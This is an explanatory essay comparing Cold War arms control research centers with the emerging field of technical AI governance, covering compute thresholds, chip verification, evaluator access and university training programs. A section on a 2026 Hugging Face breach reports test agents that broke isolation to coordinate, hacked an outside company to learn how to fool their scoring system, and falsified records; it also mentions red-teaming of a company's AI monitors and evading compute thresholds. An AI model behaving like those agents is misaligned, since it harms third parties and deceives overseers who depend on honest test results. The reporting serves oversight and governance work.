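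Other efforts failed. He wanted thicker heat shields around the plutonium power source of the Cassini spacecraft, which would fly past Earth on its way to Saturn. NASA refused to change the design and tried to get him fired. He spent much of his time working on the disposal of surplus American plutonium, which he later called a waste of time.

Von Hippel left after sixteen months, eight months earlier than he had planned. His office had shrunk from a suite with seven assistants to a desk that he shared with his deputy. His government post gave him authority to negotiate with Russia, but it put him two levels below the secretary of energy, and he had to go through the president's science adviser to reach her. As a Princeton professor he had been able to contact her directly.

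### The vote to secure Soviet weapons

In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners held President Mikhail Gorbachev captive for three days in a coup. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was falling apart, with thousands of nuclear weapons spread across several republics. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, visited Moscow that month and came home convinced that the Soviet empire was finished and that its weapons were a serious danger to both countries.

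Nunn and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed to let the president spend a billion dollars of the defense budget on humanitarian relief and on converting Soviet military industry to civilian work. Polls showed that Americans opposed such aid. In November a Democrat unexpectedly won a Senate race in Pennsylvania by telling voters that needs at home came first, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan.

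Researchers at Harvard and Stanford were already working on the problem. Since the 1980s, the Carnegie Corporation had paid for meetings between American and Soviet experts, and for joint work by Carter at Harvard, Perry at Stanford and John Steinbruner at the Brookings Institution. Perry, Steinbruner and Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, also met regularly with Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, to discuss the spread of weapons.

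That month, Carter, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, set out where the Soviet weapons and materials were and how the country might lose control of them. On November 21, Nunn and Lugar invited a group of senators to breakfast to hear Carter present the study. On November 25, the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a new plan by Nunn and Lugar to help the Soviets store and destroy their weapons.

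The Senate approved up to $500 million, which negotiators from the two houses cut to $400 million the next day. That was less than 0.14 percent of the year's $291 billion defense budget. On December 12, President Bush signed the law, which allowed but did not require him to spend the money.

### Who persuaded the Senate

The vote came only four days after Carter's briefing, which makes the Harvard study look decisive. But several other things could also explain it.

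The coup had alarmed Nunn before the study came out, and he might have acted without Harvard. The coup alone can't explain why the second plan passed, because the first had failed despite it. The second plan also cost half as much, dealt only with weapons, and had a prominent Republican sponsor. Even without hearing Carter, a senator could defend spending on destroying Soviet warheads more easily than spending on humanitarian aid.

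Soviet officials had been lobbying too. In October, Victor Mikhailov, a deputy minister in charge of making nuclear weapons, visited members of Congress to ask for $200 million to store warheads and $500 million for a plutonium storage facility. Republican Senator Ted Stevens told the Senate that the visitors had "made a very compelling case that they do need assistance." Paine and Cochran reported his remark soon afterward in *So Little Time, So Many Weapons, So Much to Do*, which did not mention the Harvard study.

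Christopher Paine and Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The council and the Federation of American Scientists had organized the Washington workshop that Mikhailov attended, so Paine and Cochran had a reason to draw attention to his visit. Still, Stevens's statement is direct evidence of what impressed one senator. Like the coup, the visit came before the first plan failed, so it doesn't by itself explain the sudden change.

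The White House deserves little credit for the vote. Shortly beforehand, Minority Leader Robert Dole could not say whether the president supported the plan. Nunn complained afterward of "a very inactive and inert White House."

Carter's briefing probably helped win over senators who now had a narrower plan to vote for, backed by two respected colleagues. Finding out how many the briefing persuaded would take a count of likely votes before and after the breakfast, or notes from senators who changed their minds. Carnegie's meetings may have mattered more than any one briefing, because through them Nunn and Lugar already knew the experts when they needed help quickly.

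Another idea from the same months is easier to trace to its author. At the October workshop, MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Mikhailov that the United States buy uranium from dismantled Soviet weapons as fuel for power plants. Neff published the proposal in The New York Times that month. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least 20,000 bombs, for sale to the United States. Neff's written proposal came before the deal, which depended on both governments and on a market for the fuel.

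### After the vote

People with ties to the centers also helped run the program. Carter took charge of it at the Pentagon in 1993. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Duffy negotiated the agreements with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Laura Holgate, who had been Carter's assistant at Harvard, later oversaw the program as a deputy assistant secretary. This is stronger evidence of a contribution than the briefing, because these people were officially responsible for the results.

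Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory during the 1990s. Duffy later said that the program had helped eliminate 2,650 missiles and bombers that could reach the United States. Although she had helped run the program, her claim is easier to check than one about influence because missiles and bombers can be counted. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors smaller government, argued in the 1990s that the program had done relatively little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and objected to spending on projects such as housing for former Soviet officers.

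Von Hippel cites a study by Sharon Weiner that found American aid also had little lasting success in moving Soviet weapons scientists into civilian work, although the money helped their closed cities survive the 1990s. He thinks the scientists' patriotism and sense of responsibility probably did more than American aid to keep nuclear materials out of the wrong hands.

### What a fair comparison would need

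The centers chose capable people who already wanted to work on security, so some of them would have had similar careers anyway. Stanford did not yet have a security center around the time von Hippel taught there. Columbia University's interviewer pointed out to Fetter that several graduate students in Stanford's physics department around then later held important policy posts. They included John Holdren, who became President Obama's science adviser, and Ernest Moniz, who became secretary of energy.

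Experts also moved between several kinds of employer, which makes it hard to credit any one employer for their later work. Before Paine joined the Natural Resources Defense Council, he had worked for the Federation of American Scientists, MIT and Senator Edward Kennedy, according to Columbia University.

As with the University of California's boot camp, a center could better estimate its effect by following the applicants it nearly admitted. Suppose 12 of 20 fellows later work in government, and so do 8 of the 20 applicants who just missed a place. The center could truthfully advertise that 60 percent of its fellows went into government, but the fellowship would seem to account for only 20 percentage points of that.

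Even that estimate would be uncertain, because with groups of 20, chance alone could shift the difference by about 30 points either way. With 200 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 10 points, but at 16 new fellows a year, Harvard would need more than 12 years of records to reach that number. Some applicants Harvard rejected might have gone to Stanford instead. If both fellowships worked equally well, comparing Harvard's fellows with those applicants would make Harvard's fellowship look useless, so the researchers would have to record any other training the rejected applicants received.

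No published study seems to have made this comparison for any of the five centers. MacArthur's reviewers thought that important policy debates might have turned out differently without the foundation's grants, but they based this judgment on interviews and examples.

Measuring influence on policy would take a different comparison, such as one between all the proposals that a center's experts took to Congress over several years, including the failures, and similar proposals that had no such help. The closest existing work may be Kutchesfahani's *Politics and the Bomb*, which compares the experts behind the Nunn–Lugar program with those behind the agency through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. Her comparison can show how experts gained influence in two very different settings, but not how often equally good experts were ignored, because both efforts succeeded.

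## What technical AI governance consists of

Technical AI governance is the use of technical analysis and tools to help make and enforce rules for artificial intelligence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) was the first broad description of the field. Mykel Kochenderfer, Stanford's next scientist co-director, was one of its 33 authors.

"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" sorts the work by task and by object. Experts may assess training data, computing power, models or products in use, get access to them, check claims about them, or protect them from theft. The paper also includes translating legal goals into technical requirements and keeping track of the industry. It leaves out research that only makes AI systems safer. The same distinction in arms control would include an engineer who works out how to count warheads but exclude one who designs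 a safer warhead.

Reuel and colleagues called many of the tools they described "hypothetical and speculative" and warned that some could do harm. Hardware that lets a regulator monitor the largest computing centers, for example, could also let a government spy on ordinary users. By 2026 some of the tools existed as prototypes, and AI companies had let outsiders examine their models and investigate a serious incident.

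### Counting computing power

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. Someone has to make, house and power those chips, so they are easier to regulate than ideas. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's law sets one of 10^26.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

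4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10^19 operations a day

10^25 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 289,000 chip-days

A developer with 10,000 of these chips would reach the European threshold in about 29 days.

The calculation is like estimating plutonium production from a reactor's power and running time, and an outsider has similar trouble determining the inputs. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they average fewer operations a second than their maximum. Suppose the maximum is 10^15 operations a second per chip, and an inspector knows only that the developer achieved between 30 and 50 percent of it. Then 10,000 chips running for 29 days performed between 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The limit lies between these two figures, so the inspector cannot tell whether the developer crossed it.

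Plutonium production is easier to check afterward than AI training. The plutonium still exists after the reactor shuts down, and the reactor's metal or graphite keeps a trace of how much it ran. A chip that has finished training a model goes on to other work, and anyone who has the model file can copy it. Inspectors therefore need records from the time of the training. They also need to know about all the chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that a developer could avoid the lower thresholds fairly cheaply by spreading the work over many small sites.

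### Why a threshold goes out of date

A bomb needs some minimum amount of plutonium, and decades of design work have not removed that requirement. AI has no known equivalent minimum for computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

A model that takes 289,000 chip-days to train today would take about 32,000 in two years at the slow end of that range and about 80 at the fast end, or ten days on eight chips. The legal threshold would still be 10^25, but a model with the abilities that worried legislators could fall far below it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to watch many more computers. If one consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, limits on computing power would probably stop working altogether.

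The range is wide partly because progress is hard to measure. One method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses as a check, is to find later models that match an older one's ability with less computing power. The paper had too few suitable models to show whether large models improve at a different rate from small ones.

A limit on big training runs might also slow the progress that undermines it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and that some tests involve training large models. But it estimates that developing RMSNorm, a technique for keeping the numbers inside a model stable, took only 1.37 × 10^20 operations. The chip in the example could do that in four days, so the limit would not have prevented RMSNorm's development.

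Even supporters of thresholds accept that a fixed number will not last. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls thresholds a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk and recommends adjusting them based on tests of what models can do. There is also little agreement on the initial threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four don't specify a threshold, and the other four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. With 10,000 of the example's chips, a developer would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest in eight years.

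### Checking where chips are and what they do

A government that agreed to limits on AI development would want to know where its rival's chips were and whether they were being used to train a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats these as separate problems, and checking that a developer's reported test results are genuine as another.

Checking location is further along because it relies on simple physics. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a computer at a known place within 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. The operator can delay the answer but cannot make the signal travel faster. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains, a quick reply is evidence that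 the chip is nearby, but a slow one does not show that it is far away. The inspector must also be sure that the right chip is answering.

According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), researchers have built a rudimentary location check for NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing the technology. In March 2026 a U.S. House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

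More ambitious designs have not reached that stage. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes putting a radio inside the chip's package, which would make reply times much more consistent, but its results come from simulations of a mobile network with no other traffic. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that could prove it was in a permitted area without revealing where. Princeton's warhead test is similarly meant to confirm a match without disclosing the warhead's design.

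It is harder to find out what a chip is computing. The developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training and record which data it used. An inspector could then rerun parts of the training and see whether the results matched. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this still requires research and development. The inspector would also be handling the developer's most valuable secrets, so one proposal is to do the checking on neutral computers that both sides trust. Designers of electronic barriers for warhead inspections faced the same problem of trust.

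Zero-knowledge proofs, which Princeton borrowed from cryptography, could protect those secrets, but they take too much computation for large training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares some methods that need less. Secure areas on a chip are fast, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Statistical fingerprints of a model's internal activity take little computation but give a weaker guarantee. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype for putting the start of a training run under the joint control of several parties.

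Since no single method is reliable enough, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining checks on the chips with external checks, such as network taps and sensors, and with whistleblower programs. A government that evaded one of these would still have to evade the others.

AI researchers have a major advantage over arms control researchers because a university can buy or rent the chips it wants to study but cannot obtain a warhead. AI researchers still need chip manufacturers' help to put most of these methods into use, and no treaty exists that would use either group's work.

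### What queries can and cannot show

Outside evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies their access by what they can see. With black-box access, they can only send the model queries and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's structure, the numbers it learned in training and its internal activity when it responds. Evaluators may get "outside-the-box" material too, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results.

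Queries can show that a model has a dangerous capability, because one clear success is enough. They are much worse at showing that a model lacks the capability, since a better-worded request might succeed. The television footage of Patriot missiles had a similar limit, since it could prove a clear miss but not a hit.

Evaluators need more than query access to answer other questions. A high test score means little if the questions were in the training data, and an evaluator has to see that data to find out. A model that refuses a question may or may not be able to answer it, and examining its internal activity might help an evaluator tell which. An evaluator who has to accept the company's description of its model is in a similar position to the experts who reviewed France's fallout estimates without the original records.

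*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that access had improved but was still inconsistent. Evaluators often could not verify what companies told them, and they had days rather than weeks to work.

### What companies allowed in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received some of the best access. In a pilot exercise in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought", the reasoning that models write out as they work, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. When METR reviewed part of a report by Anthropic in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company supplied five passages that it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. A METR employee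 also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI, and METR says this revealed several new weaknesses.

In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Even these evaluators therefore lacked part of what *Frontier AI Auditing* counts as white-box access. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings, but it could require narrow redactions, which METR could question in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, got less information and needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

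These terms followed a dispute over who controls the results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

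The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such arrangements. Think tank analysts who depend on weapons manufacturers have a similar conflict of interest. METR avoids part of this conflict by refusing payment from the companies for its assessments, but it still needs their permission for access.

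### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presented the results on August 26.

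Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days but grew to six because OpenAI invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. The terms limited them to seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and why. The terms excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI was handling the aftermath. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR was free to describe the general terms and said it had mentioned every important redaction.

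The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seemed to be looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring system, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. More than 7 percent of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments.

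METR acknowledged weaknesses in its evidence. Nobody could read so much material in six days, so the investigators relied on AI to analyze it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could in principle have lied. The investigators could not question the internal model behind the other 95 percent because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The totals for agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of motives, which required much more interpretation.

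OpenAI published its own report, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It covered events before and after the period METR examined, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

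On the web forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was glad that OpenAI had allowed the inquiry but thought the team too small and the questions too narrow. Another praised the investigators' work but argued that the report could not be independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite METR again. METR partly conceded the point, saying that its worry that a report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders had affected some judgments about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

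The best arms control comparison for METR's work is the General Accounting Office's review of the Patriot, whose auditors did not depend on the Army's goodwill for their next assignment. METR, by contrast, needed an invitation, which MIT's own investigators did not get from the Defense Department in the flight-test dispute.

### Who can do which task

A hybrid expert is someone who can do the technical analysis and also argue the policy that follows from it. Much of technical AI governance does not need one:

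| Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Measuring how quickly a chip answers a signal | Engineer |
| Making cryptographic proofs cheaper to compute | Engineer |
| Running an agreed set of tests on a model | Engineer |
| Drafting confidentiality terms for evaluators | Lawyer |
| Writing legal protections for whistleblowers | Lawyer |
| Setting and revising a limit on computing power | Hybrid expert |
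| Deciding what access a safety question requires | Hybrid expert |
| Judging whether a redaction hides a serious risk | Hybrid expert |
| Choosing the questions for an incident inquiry | Hybrid expert |

The Chip Security Act shows how legal drafting, engineering and policy judgment differ. A lawyer can write that exported chips must have location checks that are "feasible and appropriate", and an engineer can measure how accurate a check is. Somebody then has to decide whether knowing a chip's location to within 1,000 kilometers is good enough, which depends on which borders are nearby, what happens to a chip that fails the check, and how many honest customers would fail it by accident.

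Reuel and colleagues wrote a guide that matches open problems to readers from seven backgrounds, all of them technical. They assign checking what chips compute to five of these backgrounds, including cryptography and hardware engineering, but assign turning governance goals into requirements only to applied machine learning. This was a sensible way to recruit technical readers, but it leaves out the lawyers and political scientists who would have to help write those requirements.

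An engineer and a lawyer together could handle most of the hybrid tasks if they had time to explain things to each other. They would have less time in an inquiry like METR's, because when a company asks to remove a sentence, the investigator has to know at once whether the technical detail matters to the public and whether the terms of access allow an objection.

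## Whether universities can train people for technical AI governance

Universities can probably train people for much of this work, but few have a program for it. The closest counterpart to the Cold War centers is at the University of Oxford, which received funding for it in March 2025. Three of the old American centers now also study AI, mostly its effects on nuclear weapons and on competition between governments. Nonprofits run fellowships that last weeks or months instead of years.

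| Part | Arms control centers | Technical AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Patron | Ford's large grants, followed by endowments | Grants for a few years from Open Philanthropy and other donors |
| Recruits | Physicists willing to leave their field, and young political scientists | Computer scientists, engineers and mathematicians, some with policy experience already |
| Pairing of disciplines | Two directors at Stanford, mixed groups of fellows at Harvard | Two directors at Oxford, and two supervisors for each student |
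| Access to data | Public data and physics, with most weapons data classified | Public models and rented chips, with companies controlling access to their best models |
| Posts | Fellowships of a year or two, and few tenured jobs | Doctoral places and short contracts, with other jobs at companies, evaluators and think tanks |
| Customers in government | Congress, the Pentagon and the State Department | Congress, the European Union's AI Office, government AI institutes and states that regulate AI |

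An academic career should be easier to build in technical AI governance than it was in arms control, because a better way to check what a chip has computed is new computer science, while a physics department could dismiss a plutonium estimate as old physics. In 2025 Oxford's researchers held a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and received 80 submissions, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). They accepted 64 as posters, so the workshop was not very selective, and a hiring committee would probably give such a paper less weight than one in the main conference. Still, 80 submissions is a lot for a field whose first broad survey came out only in 2024.

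Adjusted for inflation, the grant recommended for the Oxford program is smaller than the one Ford gave Harvard to start its program. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recommended £4.25 million (about $5.4 million) over four years, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025). Ford's $3 million would be worth about $21 million today, because prices have risen about sevenfold since 1973.

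### Two supervisors at Oxford

Robert Trager, a social scientist who studies international relations, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning specialist, lead the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Stanford's center divided its leadership in the same way. Oxford also gives each doctoral student one supervisor from engineering or computer science and another from governance, policy or law, whereas Stanford's science fellows mostly learned policy informally.

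The students belong to the engineering or computer science department, so they should earn a doctorate that other technical departments recognize. They can work on monitoring computing power, testing models or checking a company's claims without exposing its secrets. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Why TAIG?*, each student also gets money for computing.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance Programme* lists eight doctoral students, seven of whom joined in autumn 2025. One of the eight, Ben Bucknall, had co-written the field's first broad survey before the program existed. Another, Mauricio Baker, had given a technical talk on verifying AI agreements as a RAND researcher. The program may make these students better hybrid experts, but it didn't lead them to the subject.

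Two of the program's new postdoctoral researchers moved further from their original fields. Rivka Mitchell wrote her thesis on random graphs and Isaac Friend his on quantum networks. They are more like Benoit Morel, the particle theorist who entered arms control through a Stanford fellowship.

The head of the EU's AI Office and a senior researcher from Britain's AI Security Institute spoke at Oxford's 2025 workshop. Marta Ziosi, one of the Oxford initiative's researchers, helped draft the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. This is good evidence that officials already want the staff's advice, but little evidence about the program's training, because Ziosi was not one of its students.

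The initiative tells applicants that technical researchers who understand policy are in "extremely high demand" among AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. It has an interest in saying so and can't yet cite its own graduates as evidence. A doctorate at Oxford usually takes three or four years, so most students who started in 2025 will finish in 2028 or 2029. Some may then join AI companies, where they could improve safety from inside but could no longer assess their employer independently.

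Oxford is also teaching social scientists about AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Call for Applications* offered 15 to 20 of them monthly online sessions and a three-day conference in October 2026, and required no technical background. Like the University of California's nuclear boot camp, a course this short can help people use technical advice but is unlikely to teach them to check it.

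### How the old centers study AI

Stanford's center, CISAC, advertised two AI fellowships for 2026–27, neither of which required the ability to build or test an AI model. Both were under Colin Kahl, a political scientist and former Pentagon official. One fellow would study AI in nuclear command and control and help design war games. For that position, CISAC wanted someone with a doctorate in a relevant discipline, experience with experiments or behavioral data, and "an intuition for what AI can and can't do". The other fellowship, on competition with China and rules for exporting AI, was open to lawyers as well as people with doctorates.

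The center's intake for that year also included few scientists. CISAC named 13 people, four of them visiting military officers. The nine doctoral and postdoctoral fellows included a nuclear engineer, Jacob Fritchie, and a specialist in modeling infectious diseases, Johannes Ponge. The others came from political science, history, law and philosophy. The center still offers a fellowship for natural scientists and engineers, and Mykel Kochenderfer, its next scientist co-director, will be able to supervise technical work on AI.

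Harvard's Belfer Center has a program on emerging technology that aims to produce "technology-literate policymakers and policy-literate technologists". According to *Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy*, the center is recruiting its first Nova Fellows, senior technologists with long experience in private companies. The Nova fellowship is the closest equivalent to Stanford's original science fellowship. Its fellows will know how the industry works, though some may plan to return to it.

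The same program, which Michael McQuade directs, welcomed its second group of Technology and Geopolitics Fellows in autumn 2025, whose subjects included the geopolitical effects of small AI systems. The program and Harvard's engineering school also jointly paid for three faculty projects, on AI and democracy movements, the international spread of large AI models, and AI's effect on electrical grids. According to the Belfer Center's *2025 Center-Wide Activities*, gifts from the Belfer family helped the center start new research. Harvard is studying AI policy, but these projects mostly concern AI's effects on politics and infrastructure, and would not by themselves teach someone to audit a model.

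Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security treats AI as a possible cause of nuclear war. The Carnegie Corporation gave it $500,000 over two years to study whether AI, quantum engineering and surveillance from space could help one country neutralize another's nuclear arsenal. The program's co-director, Alexander Glaser, said he saw "little evidence so far" that such technologies had changed any country's nuclear strategy, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Program on Science and Global Security Secures $500K Grant*. The old centers specialize in checking military claims against what the technology can do, and there are many new claims about AI to check. The program has also worked on the Asimov Box, a safeguard meant to stop people from misusing AI-driven robots, which is closer to technical AI governance.

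MIT has many AI researchers, but its Security Studies Program is poorly placed to train them in policy because it would first have to replace the scientists it lost.

Arms control experts elsewhere are moving toward AI too. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that more than 100 people met in California in April 2026 to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argued in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI companies can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules. If they are right, arms control experts will have to learn how companies decide to release a model, which is very different from how a government decides to deploy a missile.

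### Georgetown, Berkeley and Princeton's other center

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has far more money than Oxford's program. Since opening in 2019, it has received more than $57 million from Open Philanthropy and other donors. CSET, led in 2025 by interim executive director Helen Toner, publishes studies on subjects such as chips, AI agents and China's use of civilian technology for military purposes. It works more like a think tank than a graduate school. People can learn the job by working there, on a staff that includes policy analysts, a software engineer and a translation manager.

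Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which is separate from the nuclear program, announced 11 newcomers for 2026–27: three visiting professors, five postdoctoral researchers and three recent graduates. Only one of the five postdoctoral researchers, Eve Fleisig, has a doctorate in computer science. The others trained in psychology and social policy, politics, information studies, and sociology. According to *CITP Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows*, their subjects include how people relate to chatbots and how developers of medical AI justify their work. This kind of research is needed to decide whether an AI product is harming people, but it is of little use for checking whether a rival country is training a forbidden model.

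CITP has also started recruiting experienced technologists to advise state and local governments on regulating technology. These governments usually have fewer technical staff than the federal government, so one good adviser could make a large difference. The advisers can keep their other jobs because they do not have to live in Princeton.

The AI Policy Hub at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2022 and has hosted 18 graduate students as fellows, in three groups. They came from fields including law, computer science and social welfare, and had 11 faculty advisers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave the Hub $600,000, or about $33,000 per student. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* says the fellows helped get technical defenses into national policy but doesn't report where they later worked.

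Berkeley's Risk and Security Lab, under Andrew Reddie, started with $1.86 million from the charity Founders Pledge. In summer 2025 it planned a one-week boot camp on red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make an AI system fail. The boot camp was for early-career people from outside machine learning, and Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for it, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2025). The week could teach a lawyer or political scientist to be skeptical of a company's test results, but it would not qualify them to run the tests.

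None of these programs seems to have published a count of its former fellows by employer.

### Ten weeks instead of four years

MATS Research, a nonprofit, gives newcomers about ten weeks of supervised work on AI safety. It says its autumn 2026 fellows in Berkeley and London receive housing, meals, a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. Budgeting more for computing than for the stipend makes sense for this work and lets fellows find out fairly quickly whether it suits them.

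Think tanks recruit people further along in their careers. Yvette Bourcicot, listed as a senior fellow in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, had spent more than two decades in national security and technology policy. She had been a senior Army official, worked for Facebook and Airbnb, and co-written the Defense Department's first framework for governing weapons that use AI. A fellowship can give someone like her time to write, but it can't give a young engineer comparable experience.

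TechCongress sends people with technical experience to work for members of Congress. One of its January 2026 fellows, Nate Owens, went to the office of Senator Eric Schmitt after supporting the Coast Guard's first use of a computer vision model across its aircraft. Like the congressional fellowships that Stanford students once proposed, the program doesn't need a research center.

Government AI institutes and private evaluators can also teach people on the job. METR's staff have spent weeks inside AI companies, reading records that a university student would be unlikely to see. That experience may be more useful to a future evaluator than another year of courses. But employees learn what their employer needs, and they may have little time for questions outside their paid work.

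### Pay and chips

In 2026, Oxford advertised a two-year postdoctoral job on AI risk at £49,119 to £58,265 a year, according to TSG Lab. That is about $63,000 to $74,000 at the exchange rate used for the Open Philanthropy grant. MATS pays at a rate of $60,000 a year, so universities can compete with fellowships on pay. They find it much harder to compete with AI companies, which can offer experienced researchers far higher salaries and own the chips and models.

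Computing costs put some research out of reach. Reaching the EU's training threshold took about 289,000 chip-days in the earlier example. Suppose renting a chip costs $2 an hour:

289,000 × 24 × $2 ≈ $13.9 million

That amount, for one training run, is more than two and a half times Oxford's entire four-year grant. A MATS fellow's $8,000 would pay for about 167 chip-days a month, which is plenty for measuring how fast a chip responds to a signal or for testing a small public model. A university can therefore fund much of the verification research itself, but it needs a company's help to study the most capable systems.

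The U.S. government is trying to close this gap with AI Forge, a program that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced in 2026. Universities would lead the projects, and AI companies would supply models, chips and expertise. Matthew Marge, who manages the program at DARPA, said in NSF's announcement that it was hard for universities or companies alone to pursue research that is both large in scale and deeply tied to national security.

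The projects cover how to understand AI systems, keep them under control and protect them from attack. Much of this is safety research rather than governance, although better tools for seeing what happens inside a model could also help an inspector. DARPA expected each project to last up to a year and cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. A doctoral student needs support for several years, so a professor would have to keep winning new projects to support one student to graduation. By late August 2026, 129 institutions had joined and no projects had started, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.

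AI Forge also raises the problem of who chooses the research questions. Eight AI companies attended the workshop that defined its research challenges, along with military and intelligence officials. These participants know the hard technical problems, but they are less likely to suggest research on whether regulators should be able to overrule them. Companies also fund universities in more familiar ways. Helen Nissenbaum, who works on privacy and technology ethics, is spending 2026–27 at Princeton as its Microsoft Visiting Professor. The title at least makes the connection public, and it doesn't by itself show that Microsoft influences her research.

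### Who will need these people

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. More work for people who can examine a model and defend their findings should also come from Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, from California's auditor registry, and from the companies' pledges to admit embedded evaluators.

Oxford alone could not meet a modest demand. If five companies each admitted six evaluators, as Anthropic did with METR, they would need 30 people. At seven students a year, Oxford would take more than four years to enroll that many, and several more to finish training the last of them. But most embedded evaluators won't need doctorates, and Anthropic has already turned to the consulting firm Accenture. So laws that create jobs for auditors may not create any for university graduates with this training.

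The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes a consortium to develop ways to verify what AI developers are doing. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead it jointly with industry, and it would arrange for hardware test sites and a data center that inspectors could fully check. Universities might get research money from DARPA and the National Science Foundation. This division of labor is sensible for building equipment quickly, since companies own the data centers and governments would use the results. But it would make universities contractors rather than the places where researchers set the field's priorities.

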